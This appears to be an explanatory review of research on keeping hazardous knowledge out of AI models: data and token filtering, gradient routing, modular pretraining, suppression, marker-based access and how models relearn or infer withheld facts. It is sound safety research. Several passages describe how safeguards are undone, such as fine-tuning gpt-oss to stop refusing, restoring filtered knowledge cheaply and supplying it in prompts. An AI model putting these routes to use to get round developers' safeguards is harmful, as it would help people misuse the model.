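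The effect looks smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much text rather than too little, whereas Anthropic chose a threshold that caused no significant loss on its tests of harmless capabilities. Anthropic also covered more subjects and gives its model's size only as "medium", so the two results are hard to compare directly. Anthropic did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

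Later experience at Anthropic may have been less encouraging. Jerry Wei, a researcher there, has written that filtering did not provide enough assurance against misuse, and expects the problem to grow as models use tools to look up information. Wei gave no figures. A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* replied that, to judge this result, outsiders would need to know how strict the filter was, whether harmless biology text replaced what it removed, and whether the tests resembled a textbook quiz or an expert's work.

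### Filtering words instead of documents

Both experiments removed whole documents, but a travel article may contain a single sentence about celadon. The filter must then either let that sentence through or discard the whole article. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English documents that quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026) mention that case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they try removing individual tokens.

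The study used medicine as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, and aimed to remove it from the model while keeping biology and everything else. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. *Loss masking* lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. *Removal* doesn't train the model to predict them either, and also replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model can't read it.

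Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest models, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. Removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Both slowdowns increased with model size, because filtered models improve at medicine much more slowly than unfiltered ones as they get larger. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in some of their tests of protein models.

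The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token removal also cut the correctness of their written answers to common health questions at least tenfold. Their performance fell slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

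A slowdown of 7,000 sounds like a barrier that nobody could cross, but it describes training on the filtered data. Someone who has medical text can add it by fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford measured how much text it took for the 1.8-billion-parameter models to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Fine-tuning text needed to catch up, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
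| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

In Rathi and Radford's tests, document filtering was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had reported an advantage of more than ten times. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. Rathi and Radford used a different unlearning method and measured how well models predicted medical text, and medicine is a much broader subject than the hazardous part of biology. Their result is still a reason not to treat the larger figure as a general property of filtering. They also found that larger models started out further behind after filtering but needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their original training.

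When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they lowered its threshold to remove far more text, but the models then did worse on everything else.

Token removal unexpectedly helped when the team trained models to refuse medical questions. Models trained with token removal refused about twice as many of these questions as an unfiltered model did, with no clear increase in refusals of other questions. Models trained with document filtering refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

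Token filtering might also address part of Anthropic's complaint that filtering gives a developer only one version of a model. Rathi and Radford report that most of the effect appears early in training. They conclude that a developer could train the missing material back in for vetted users at reasonable cost, without retraining from scratch. They expect this to be expensive for an outsider.

Nobody knows whether the effect of filtering keeps growing in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse, because a capable enough model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. The largest model in these published comparisons has 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many.

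### Why OpenAI saw no effect

The main published result on the other side comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. OpenAI reports in the model card that it used a filter from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biology, from the pretraining data. It also roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced as gpt-oss's had. The two models scored similarly on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse in biology if the reduction had worked. Instead, it did about as well as its general ability would predict. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

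This conflicts with the other experiments less than it seems to, because halving the text on a subject is very different from removing it. If 400,000 documents explain celadon, halving them leaves 200,000, which is 50 times as many as the hypothetical 99% filter left. Halving may make little difference to facts that appear often, since even a tenfold cut only halved the amount Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored.

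OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled. O'Brien, Chen, and Rathi and Radford all trained matching models that differed mainly in their filters, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products. Their other differences could easily mask an effect as small as the three points Anthropic found.

The kind of test may also affect the result. OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment had failed. A strong reasoning model might do much of that with general biology, which nobody had tried to remove. Filtering could then remove facts and still have little effect on the model's ability to solve practical problems. The positive results don't rule this out, because they come from small models that mostly answered short questions or predicted text.

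Wallace and colleagues also estimated what a well-funded group could do with the released weights. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and trained it further in biology and web browsing. On their own biology tests, it did slightly better than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one and worse on the rest. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it was about as good as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The filter did not keep gpt-oss below other leading open models of the time.

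They saw some hope in the negative result, because if training on less biology data made so little difference, an attacker might also gain little by adding the missing data back. But a filter that doesn't lower the model's ability isn't a safeguard, even if restoring the data adds little.

### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance* and wrote much of the paper, said he was somewhat worried that it had been too optimistic. He did not withdraw any results. He argued that filtering stops a model from learning a subject in pretraining but is insufficient for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them on the missing text or put the text in a prompt. The paper reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien now thinks it should have emphasized them more.

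He also changed his mind about how much such a model could help. The paper had argued that the model would add little, because a person with a search tool could find the harmful text without it. O'Brien now considers this a mistake that came from thinking about the chatbots of mid-2025. An AI agent is more useful than those chatbots because it can act on a document as well as repeat it. He says that he knows how to program and still gets an enormous amount of help from agents that run his experiments around the clock.

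That example is about software, where an agent can do the whole job. O'Brien's point is therefore strongest for computer security and for the planning stages of biological work, and it would apply more widely if agents could run laboratory equipment.

O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable. He wants developers to invest in models that resist learning a chosen subject and can't reason about it even when given the text. He thinks the science needed for this will be hard.

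The people who replied to O'Brien disagreed with him mainly about what companies were doing. One argued that companies which use filtering as marketing tend to release weak models, so their claims hardly matter. O'Brien cited Kimi K3.1 Pro in response. He regards it as a consequential model, and thinks removing hacking data from its training had a weak effect even on Moonshot's own test. The critic accepted that the model Moonshot had shown was consequential but doubted that the version with public weights would be. Moonshot has since released weights for a model that was the leading open-weight model in early December, which supports O'Brien on this point.

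Another reader, who had seen open-weight developers publish little about filtering, asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. A third had become more optimistic about filtering.

### What developers report

Most AI companies disclose very little about how they filter training data. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025, they found none that gave precise details of what the filter removed, how it worked, how much it removed or how the result was checked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She thinks they keep quiet about pretraining to protect their competitive position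 and because of copyright concerns.

OpenAI states in its model card what subject its filter covers and where the filter came from. Anthropic says it explored filtering in earlier work but lists refusals and classifiers as its current safeguards, so it is unclear whether any of its released models were trained on filtered data. Moonshot has published a before-and-after comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it covers only computer security and the later stages of training. Filtering is also a common precaution for models of DNA and proteins, as Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

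The word "filtering" can cover many different steps, as it does for Beam, which Reflection released with open weights in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of the company's safety work. It then describes removing duplicates, so that the model memorises less, and removing personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material. It describes no filter for biological, chemical or hacking knowledge. Reflection plans to add filters for individual harms in future training.

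For now, Beam's protection against misuse comes mostly from training it to refuse. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures describe the model before anyone fine-tunes it. Reflection judged the release acceptable because it found Beam added little to the danger already posed by comparable open models. Any filter the company builds later will apply only to its later models.

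## Can training keep hazardous knowledge separate or make it hard to learn?

Filtering and unlearning both aim for a model that lacks hazardous knowledge, but such a model is no use to a vaccine laboratory that needs the knowledge. A developer can instead confine the knowledge to weights that are easy to delete, then give customers versions with or without those weights. Another proposal makes the model perform badly on the subject throughout pretraining, so that it learns the subject more slowly later. A third marks hazardous sentences in the training data, so that the model answers questions about them only when the developer supplies the mark.

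### Controlling which weights learn

At each step of training, the algorithm calculates each weight's *gradient*, which is how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because all the weights move, what the model learns from a page spreads through the whole network and is hard to find and remove afterwards.

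*Gradient routing* multiplies each gradient by a number called a mask, which depends on what the text is about. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

Suppose a page about celadon produces a gradient of 2 for each of two weights, and the step size is 0.01. Ordinary training would lower both weights by 0.02. If the developer sets the mask to 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the model still uses both weights to predict the page, but only the second changes. After thousands of such pages, most of what the model knows about celadon should be in weights that the developer chose in advance and can delete.

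*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with small, harmless examples. In one, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 into half of those numbers and 5 to 9 into the other half. A program given only the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

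Cloud and colleagues routed just the word "California" to a single number in a language model's internal representations. Words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" ended up there too, although nobody had routed them. The researchers call this *absorption*, and suggest that once some weights specialise in California, they also help to predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct. Absorption matters for hazardous knowledge because no developer can label every relevant page.

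The removable part of a model can be small. *Beyond Data Filtering*, earlier Anthropic work, removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, along with one of 32 attention heads, the units that carry information between words. After the deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the biology performance of a model trained on everything. A model trained with the study's strictest data filter needed the same amount, while one unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. The method also made training about 5% or 6% less efficient.

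### A module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, is called *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM. For each subject, it adds a small group of neurons, called a *module*, to every layer. When the model trains on virology text, the general weights and the virology module predict together while the other modules stay off. The virology module learns from all of this text.

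The researchers froze the general weights for only some of the specialist text, although Anthropic's summary describes them as temporarily frozen on such text. The general weights learned from about 30% of the specialist batches in the first experiment and half in the later ones. Freezing them every time separates the subjects more cleanly but makes the whole model slightly worse, because specialist text also teaches general skills. On general text, the researchers sometimes switched on a randomly chosen module so that the model would work well with or without it.

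After training, the developer can keep or delete each module. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 versions from one training run, whereas filtering would take 16 runs.

Roland and colleagues compared versions using a *compute ratio*, which compares each version with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 1 means that the version predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model did at the end of training, and 0.5 means that it predicts as well as the ordinary model did halfway through.

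The first experiment trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, had their own modules.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
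| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics look high because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English, which the model learned from the other stories. GRAM did almost exactly as well as filtering. The unlearning method removed less, and a little fine-tuning restored nearly all of what it had removed.

The second, more realistic experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a niche programming language. GRAM again came close to filtering, including after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. The modules also worked together. With all four on, the model predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, though it had never trained with that combination.

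A simpler approach did about as well in this test. The researchers trained a model on general text only, then trained a separate adapter for each subject. The adapters interfered with one another when all were turned on at once, but this might not matter to a developer who needs only one subject at a time.

For the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared them with models trained on filtered data. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. As models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size and recovered less of the gap when fine-tuned. But they note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The widening gap is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since danger presumably depends on a model's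 absolute ability.

All three experiments measured text prediction rather than practical tasks, and none tested whether the separation survives post-training. The fine-tuning test also simulated someone with little data. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many tokens to test their filtered models. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

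### Moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM must be used from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for models that have already learned the hazardous material. REX works on *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

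*Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a method called REX as part of the design of the Safin-1.5 model. REX first finds the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does, copies them and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts. The developer can then delete the copies and apply light unlearning to what remains.

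Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, scored 83.2% on WMDP biology before REX. After REX, it scored 80.8% with the extra experts and 32.4% without them, so vetted users would have access to nearly all the knowledge, while the public version would lose most of it. The public version's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with much of the loss in biology and health.

Jin and colleagues also report that after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the public version scored 42.8%, while a model unlearned with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. This comparison favours REX because the researchers fine-tuned the REX model with its extra experts attached, then deleted those experts and whatever they had relearned. A company could do the same in its own post-training, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the extra experts. The result therefore doesn't show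 how well that version would resist fine-tuning by an outsider.

### Making a subject harder to learn

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggested that defences against tampering might work better if developers built them in during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested a version of this with medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting that text.

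Gradient ascent tends to damage a model when it is applied after training. Here it did little general harm, perhaps because the ordinary training between those steps kept reinforcing everything else. The models did get worse at biology, the subject closest to the hazardous knowledge, and the decline was somewhat larger than with filtering alone.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a database of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The last column below assumes about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, as in the study.

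| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed with suppression | Multiple | Suppression figure as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 | 0.010% |

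A 20-fold increase in training would barely hinder someone with modest means, because the starting amount is tiny. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 2.09 million tokens on the largest model comes to about 13 quadrillion operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 200 trillion operations a second would finish in about a minute, and renting it for that long would cost a few cents. After filtering alone, the same job would take about three seconds.

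Catching up would cost more for larger models. As a share of pretraining, the suppression figure shows no clear trend with model size. If it stayed at 0.010% for a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, catching up would take 200 million tokens and about 170 hours of chip time. This would cost a few hundred dollars and require the skill to run the training. Nobody has tested suppression on a model close to that size.

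Finding the text may take more effort than the computing. At three-quarters of a word per token, 0.10 million tokens is about 15 scientific papers of 5,000 words each, and 2.09 million is about 300. The difference hardly matters in this test because medical papers are free and plentiful, but it could matter more for a subject on which little has been published.

The ability to predict medical papers is also easier to restore than medical knowledge. In longer runs, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than filtered ones at the end of fine-tuning, but by then they were no better protected than models trained with Rathi and Radford's token filtering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the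 model will relearn it slowly. Multiples like these describe particular tests and are not guarantees.

### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model should keep hazardous knowledge because it needs that knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous and should be refused. Without it, a model trained only to refuse may turn down anything that mentions a virus.

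Their method, *token inoculation*, further trains an already trained model on biology papers, with a special marker in front of each sentence that a scoring program rates as hazardous. They then fine-tune the model on hazardous questions, teaching it to answer when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. The company leaves the marker out when it serves the public. Typing the marker into a question did not help users get answers, and the model refused them slightly more often.

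The main test used a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

| Training | Hazard proxy (WMDP biology) | Average on biology, virology and non-science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Refusal training alone blocked the most hazardous questions but made the model useless for harmless ones.

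Lee and colleagues also asked questions without answer choices, and the inoculated model refused 87.9% of the hazardous ones. The model unlearned with RMU refused almost none and usually gave wrong answers instead. Language models acting as judges still found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its answers, compared with 6.9% for token inoculation. Wrong answers can waste a novice's time, as Zhang and colleagues observed, but they may still be harmful.

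To test whether knowledge improves refusals, they varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions (a correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs), which moderately supports their argument. However, Rathi and Radford got selective refusals from models that had hardly learned the subject, so keeping the knowledge may help without being necessary.

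### Versions for vetted users

Companies that restrict access today usually restrict whole models and accounts, so a customer gets either everything a model can do or a model that is weaker at everything. With modules, a vaccine laboratory could have virology without computer security, and a hospital's security team could have the reverse. A developer of open-weight models could publish the version without modules and offer the full version on its own servers. A laboratory that needed the virology module would then have to send its data to the developer, which removes one of the main reasons to use an open model.

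Someone also has to decide who qualifies for the full version. Students, small clinics and researchers who never apply would get the reduced one, and REX's losses in biology and health suggest that they would notice the difference. Vetting can also fail to keep people out. Anthropic found that scientists in regions where it doesn't offer Claude were using it through resellers.

Suppression does not produce a separate version of the model for vetted users. A medical school that wanted to fine-tune a suppressed model would face the same resistance as an attacker, though in the published tests that resistance was easy to overcome.

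A company using token inoculation could insert the marker for approved customers. Without the marker, the inoculated model refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions that had no answer choices. That is better than the 48.2% with refusal training alone, but still a serious nuisance for a virologist.

### When the labels are wrong

Gradient routing works better than filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels at random. With GRAM, a gradient routing method, they trained on the unlabelled text with every module on, and with filtering they treated all of it as harmless. The compute ratio for removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. General performance was slightly lower with GRAM, at 0.96 against 0.99.

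*Beyond Data Filtering* measured the leakage directly in its experiment on removing Spanish. The model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after the deletion it retained only as much as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the material had leaked into the remaining weights.

Both tests removed labels at random, but a real classifier may make systematic errors, such as missing every page on one potters' forum. If no labelled page resembles the missed ones, the module may never specialise in the knowledge they contain. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used labels that systematically missed some cases, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

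Labelling a hazardous page as harmless can be worse than leaving it unlabelled. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, text labelled as harmless trains only the general weights, so the hazardous knowledge goes into the part of the model that the developer will keep. If harmless text is labelled as hazardous, its knowledge goes into the removable part, which is available to vetted users but not to the public.

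Suppression trains the model against harmless text that the classifier labels as medical. In token inoculation, marking too many sentences makes the model less accurate on ordinary virology, while marking too few lets it answer more hazardous questions.

### When the full weights leak

A company that offers vetted users a full version of a GRAM or REX model has to store that version, and a thief who copies it gets the hazardous knowledge too. A filtered model has no such version to steal, so GRAM and REX are riskier in this respect. The company could keep the modules on separate, better-guarded machines, since ordinary customers never need them, but it would lose some of the convenience of serving everyone from one model.

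Suppression produces only the version meant for release, so it leaves nothing more for a thief to steal. Token inoculation is the most vulnerable to theft, because every copy of the model contains the hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues designed it for companies that keep their weights private, and say that an open-weight release would need other defences as well. Whoever runs the model controls the marker, so very few bits separate the restricted model from the unrestricted one, as with the route planner that can seek hills instead of avoiding them.

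## Can a model work out or look up what it was never taught?

Filtering, unlearning and separate modules control what a model's weights contain. A model can still get the withheld knowledge from a user or a search tool, infer it from hints left in the training data, or rediscover it by reasoning and experiment.

### A big striped cat

In the Google DeepMind paper *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that removing knowledge can't control a model that is good at using its prompt. They divide knowledge into *axioms*, the basic knowledge a model has, and *theorems*, which it can build from them. In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops.

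Suppose a developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has "cat", and it needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. If a user describes a big striped cat, under any name, the model can reason about it as well as before. Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*. If M is the original model and M′ is the model without tigers, then

M′(description + question) ≈ M(question)

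The same is true of a model whose training data never mentioned tigers, so better unlearning can't solve the problem. The description is also compact, since picking "big", "striped" and "cat" out of 1,000 basic concepts takes only about 30 bits.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen prompts and answers, though they expect the screening to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. They ran no experiments to support their argument, but O'Brien and colleagues later found that filtered models could use passages supplied in the prompt.

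The argument shows that removing knowledge from a model is not enough on its own, but removal can still be useful. A user has to know what a tiger is to describe one to the model, so removal can still hold back someone who doesn't have the description. It does little against someone who has the right document and wants help applying it. A search tool narrows this difference because the model can look for the document itself. The search works only if somebody has published the document and the user or the model has some idea what to look for.

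### City 50337

A filter that removes every explicit statement of a fact may still leave indirect evidence of it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such evidence. They replaced Paris's name with "City 50337" and gave four other cities similar code names. Then they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between these five cities and known ones at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training example linked a code name to the city's real name.

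When asked to name the disguised cities, the model was right 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred on multiple-choice questions about local food, where it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, even though the other choices came from neighbouring countries.

Three exact distances are usually enough to locate a point on a globe. The model had plenty of evidence, about 5,000 noisy training examples for each city, but it saw them one at a time. GPT-3.5 failed at the task when it was instead given up to 200 examples together in a prompt and, again, did not write out its reasoning.

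Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the term *out-of-context reasoning* for cases in which a model reaches a conclusion through nontrivial reasoning that doesn't appear in its context window. The reasoning can be inductive, as when a model identifies City 50337 from a pattern behind many examples, or deductive, as when it combines two separate facts to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

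Treutlein and colleagues did not think the models of 2024 were likely to piece together hazardous knowledge in this way. The ability was unreliable, worked best on simple patterns and depended on specially made training data. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so they thought the ability might improve with scale.

Deduction has improved a great deal since then. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and made them answer without first reasoning in writing. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt needed a workaround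 to stop that model from reasoning in writing.

The models in that test already knew the separate facts from pretraining. Newly taught facts seem harder to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A filter may therefore be less effective if it leaves one obscure hint that can be combined with common knowledge than if it leaves two obscure hints that only make sense together.

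A model can also apply what it infers from its training data to unrelated subjects. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. It then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

These experiments probably understate what current models can infer, because most of them didn't let the model reason in writing, which current models normally do at length before they answer. Written reasoning would help a model combine the hints it can recall, but not a hint that it saw once in training and never stored.

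### Removing what a fact follows from

A model can also infer an unlearned fact from facts it still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning *superficial* if it removes a fact but leaves others that imply it, and *deep* if the fact no longer follows from what is left. In a Harry Potter example from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

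They chose 100 such facts for each of two open-weight models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and searched for the chains of other facts that supported each one. They then compared three forget sets. The first contained only the target facts, and the second added every supporting fact they had found. The third instead added a *minimum cut*, the smallest set of supporting facts whose removal breaks every known chain. The results below are for NPO with a retain set. A chain score of 0 means the supporting chains are as strong as before, and 1 means they are all broken.

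| Facts removed | Qwen3.5: chain score | Qwen3.5: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4: chain score | Gemma 4: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all support | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing all the support broke the chains but also changed most of Gemma's answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut did much less damage, and on Qwen3.5 it broke nearly as many chains. But it may not work as well on a whole subject. When Wang and colleagues went from 50 target facts to 200 on Qwen3.5, the average chain score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. The score also measures whether the supporting facts survive, so it doesn't show how often a model would work out the missing fact.

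### Facts that reasoning can't reach

Some facts are *arbitrary*, meaning they don't follow from anything else a model knows. Li's work on incompressible knowledge uses the example of Hackergame, a computer security contest that began at a Chinese university in 2014. A model can't calculate that year the way it can calculate the value of 2 to the power of 100, which is *derivable*.

Li has asked new models about Hackergame for years. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Better reasoning could not have produced those names, so the later model must have learned them from text.

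A broader test supports the same conclusion. By one estimate, the skill that models fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li looked for a similar trend in knowledge of obscure facts across 100 open-weight models with known release dates. Accuracy rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and about a tenth of what the trend in skills would predict. Larger models did know more of these facts. So better reasoning should make it steadily easier for models to work out knowledge that can be derived, but arbitrary facts still have to come from outside the model.

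A model can partly work out many facts it was never taught. General knowledge narrows a founding year to a few centuries, and picking the exact year requires the 9 bits that Li counts. Similarly, a potter could use chemistry to rule out some glaze recipes, but not to find which of the others gives the best colour.

### A million glazes

An arbitrary fact is hard to guess when each guess takes a long time to check, but hints can make it much easier. Suppose a lost glaze has four ingredients, each in one of 32 possible amounts, and nothing suggests that one recipe is more likely than another. Each amount takes 5 bits to specify, so the whole recipe takes only 20 bits. A potter without the recipe faces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities and would have to try about half of them on average.

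If b bits are missing, hints supply h of them, and each check costs c, the average cost of finding the answer is about

c × 2^(b − h) ÷ 2

| Hints available | Average number of guesses | Time at a thousandth of a second each | Time at a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 524,288 | 9 minutes | 1,435 years |
| 10 bits | 512 | half a second | 17 months |
| 15 bits | 16 | almost none | 16 days |

The third column is closer to software work, and the last column is closer to laboratory work, where 15 bits of hints would reduce a hopeless search to about two weeks.

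Running checks in parallel can shorten the search. A kiln that fires 100 test tiles a day would cut 1,435 years to about 14. Partial feedback helps far more. If the potter can judge each ingredient separately, there are at most 4 × 32 = 128 recipes to try instead of a million. A program's error message often gives that kind of feedback by pointing to the faulty part, whereas a failed experiment may show only that something went wrong.

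Although a more capable model can't reduce the number of bits in an arbitrary fact, it can find more hints in what it already knows and design experiments that each reveal more. Every extra bit it gets this way halves the remaining work, so a modest improvement in reasoning could matter a great deal, even in a laboratory.

### Reinventing known algorithms

A fact can be derivable but still very hard to derive. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to suppress 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, in three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then gave the models programming problems that called for the suppressed algorithm. The models could run code, get feedback on failed solutions and try again. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm.

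Nine of the 20 algorithms, including the six that a programming site rated hardest, were never recovered by any model without hints. The models recovered simpler algorithms more often. The two models that reason in writing recovered Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, in 56% and 88% of their attempts.

When the prompt included a step-by-step description of the algorithm, both reasoning models succeeded at least once with each of the 20 algorithms, and their average success rates rose from 30% and 35% to about 73%. One model's success rate with Strassen's method for multiplying grids of numbers rose from zero to 88%. The models had the skill to carry out these algorithms but lacked the idea, which a paragraph could supply.

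Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as a rough upper limit on these models' ability to invent, because unlearning may have left traces of the algorithm that helped. But part of the unlearning taught the models to avoid questions about the algorithm, which could have made them avoid the solution too. The models' success with hints makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The limit also applies only to small models, and larger ones have since gone well beyond rediscovery.

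### An attack nobody had found

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for computers to check that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees.

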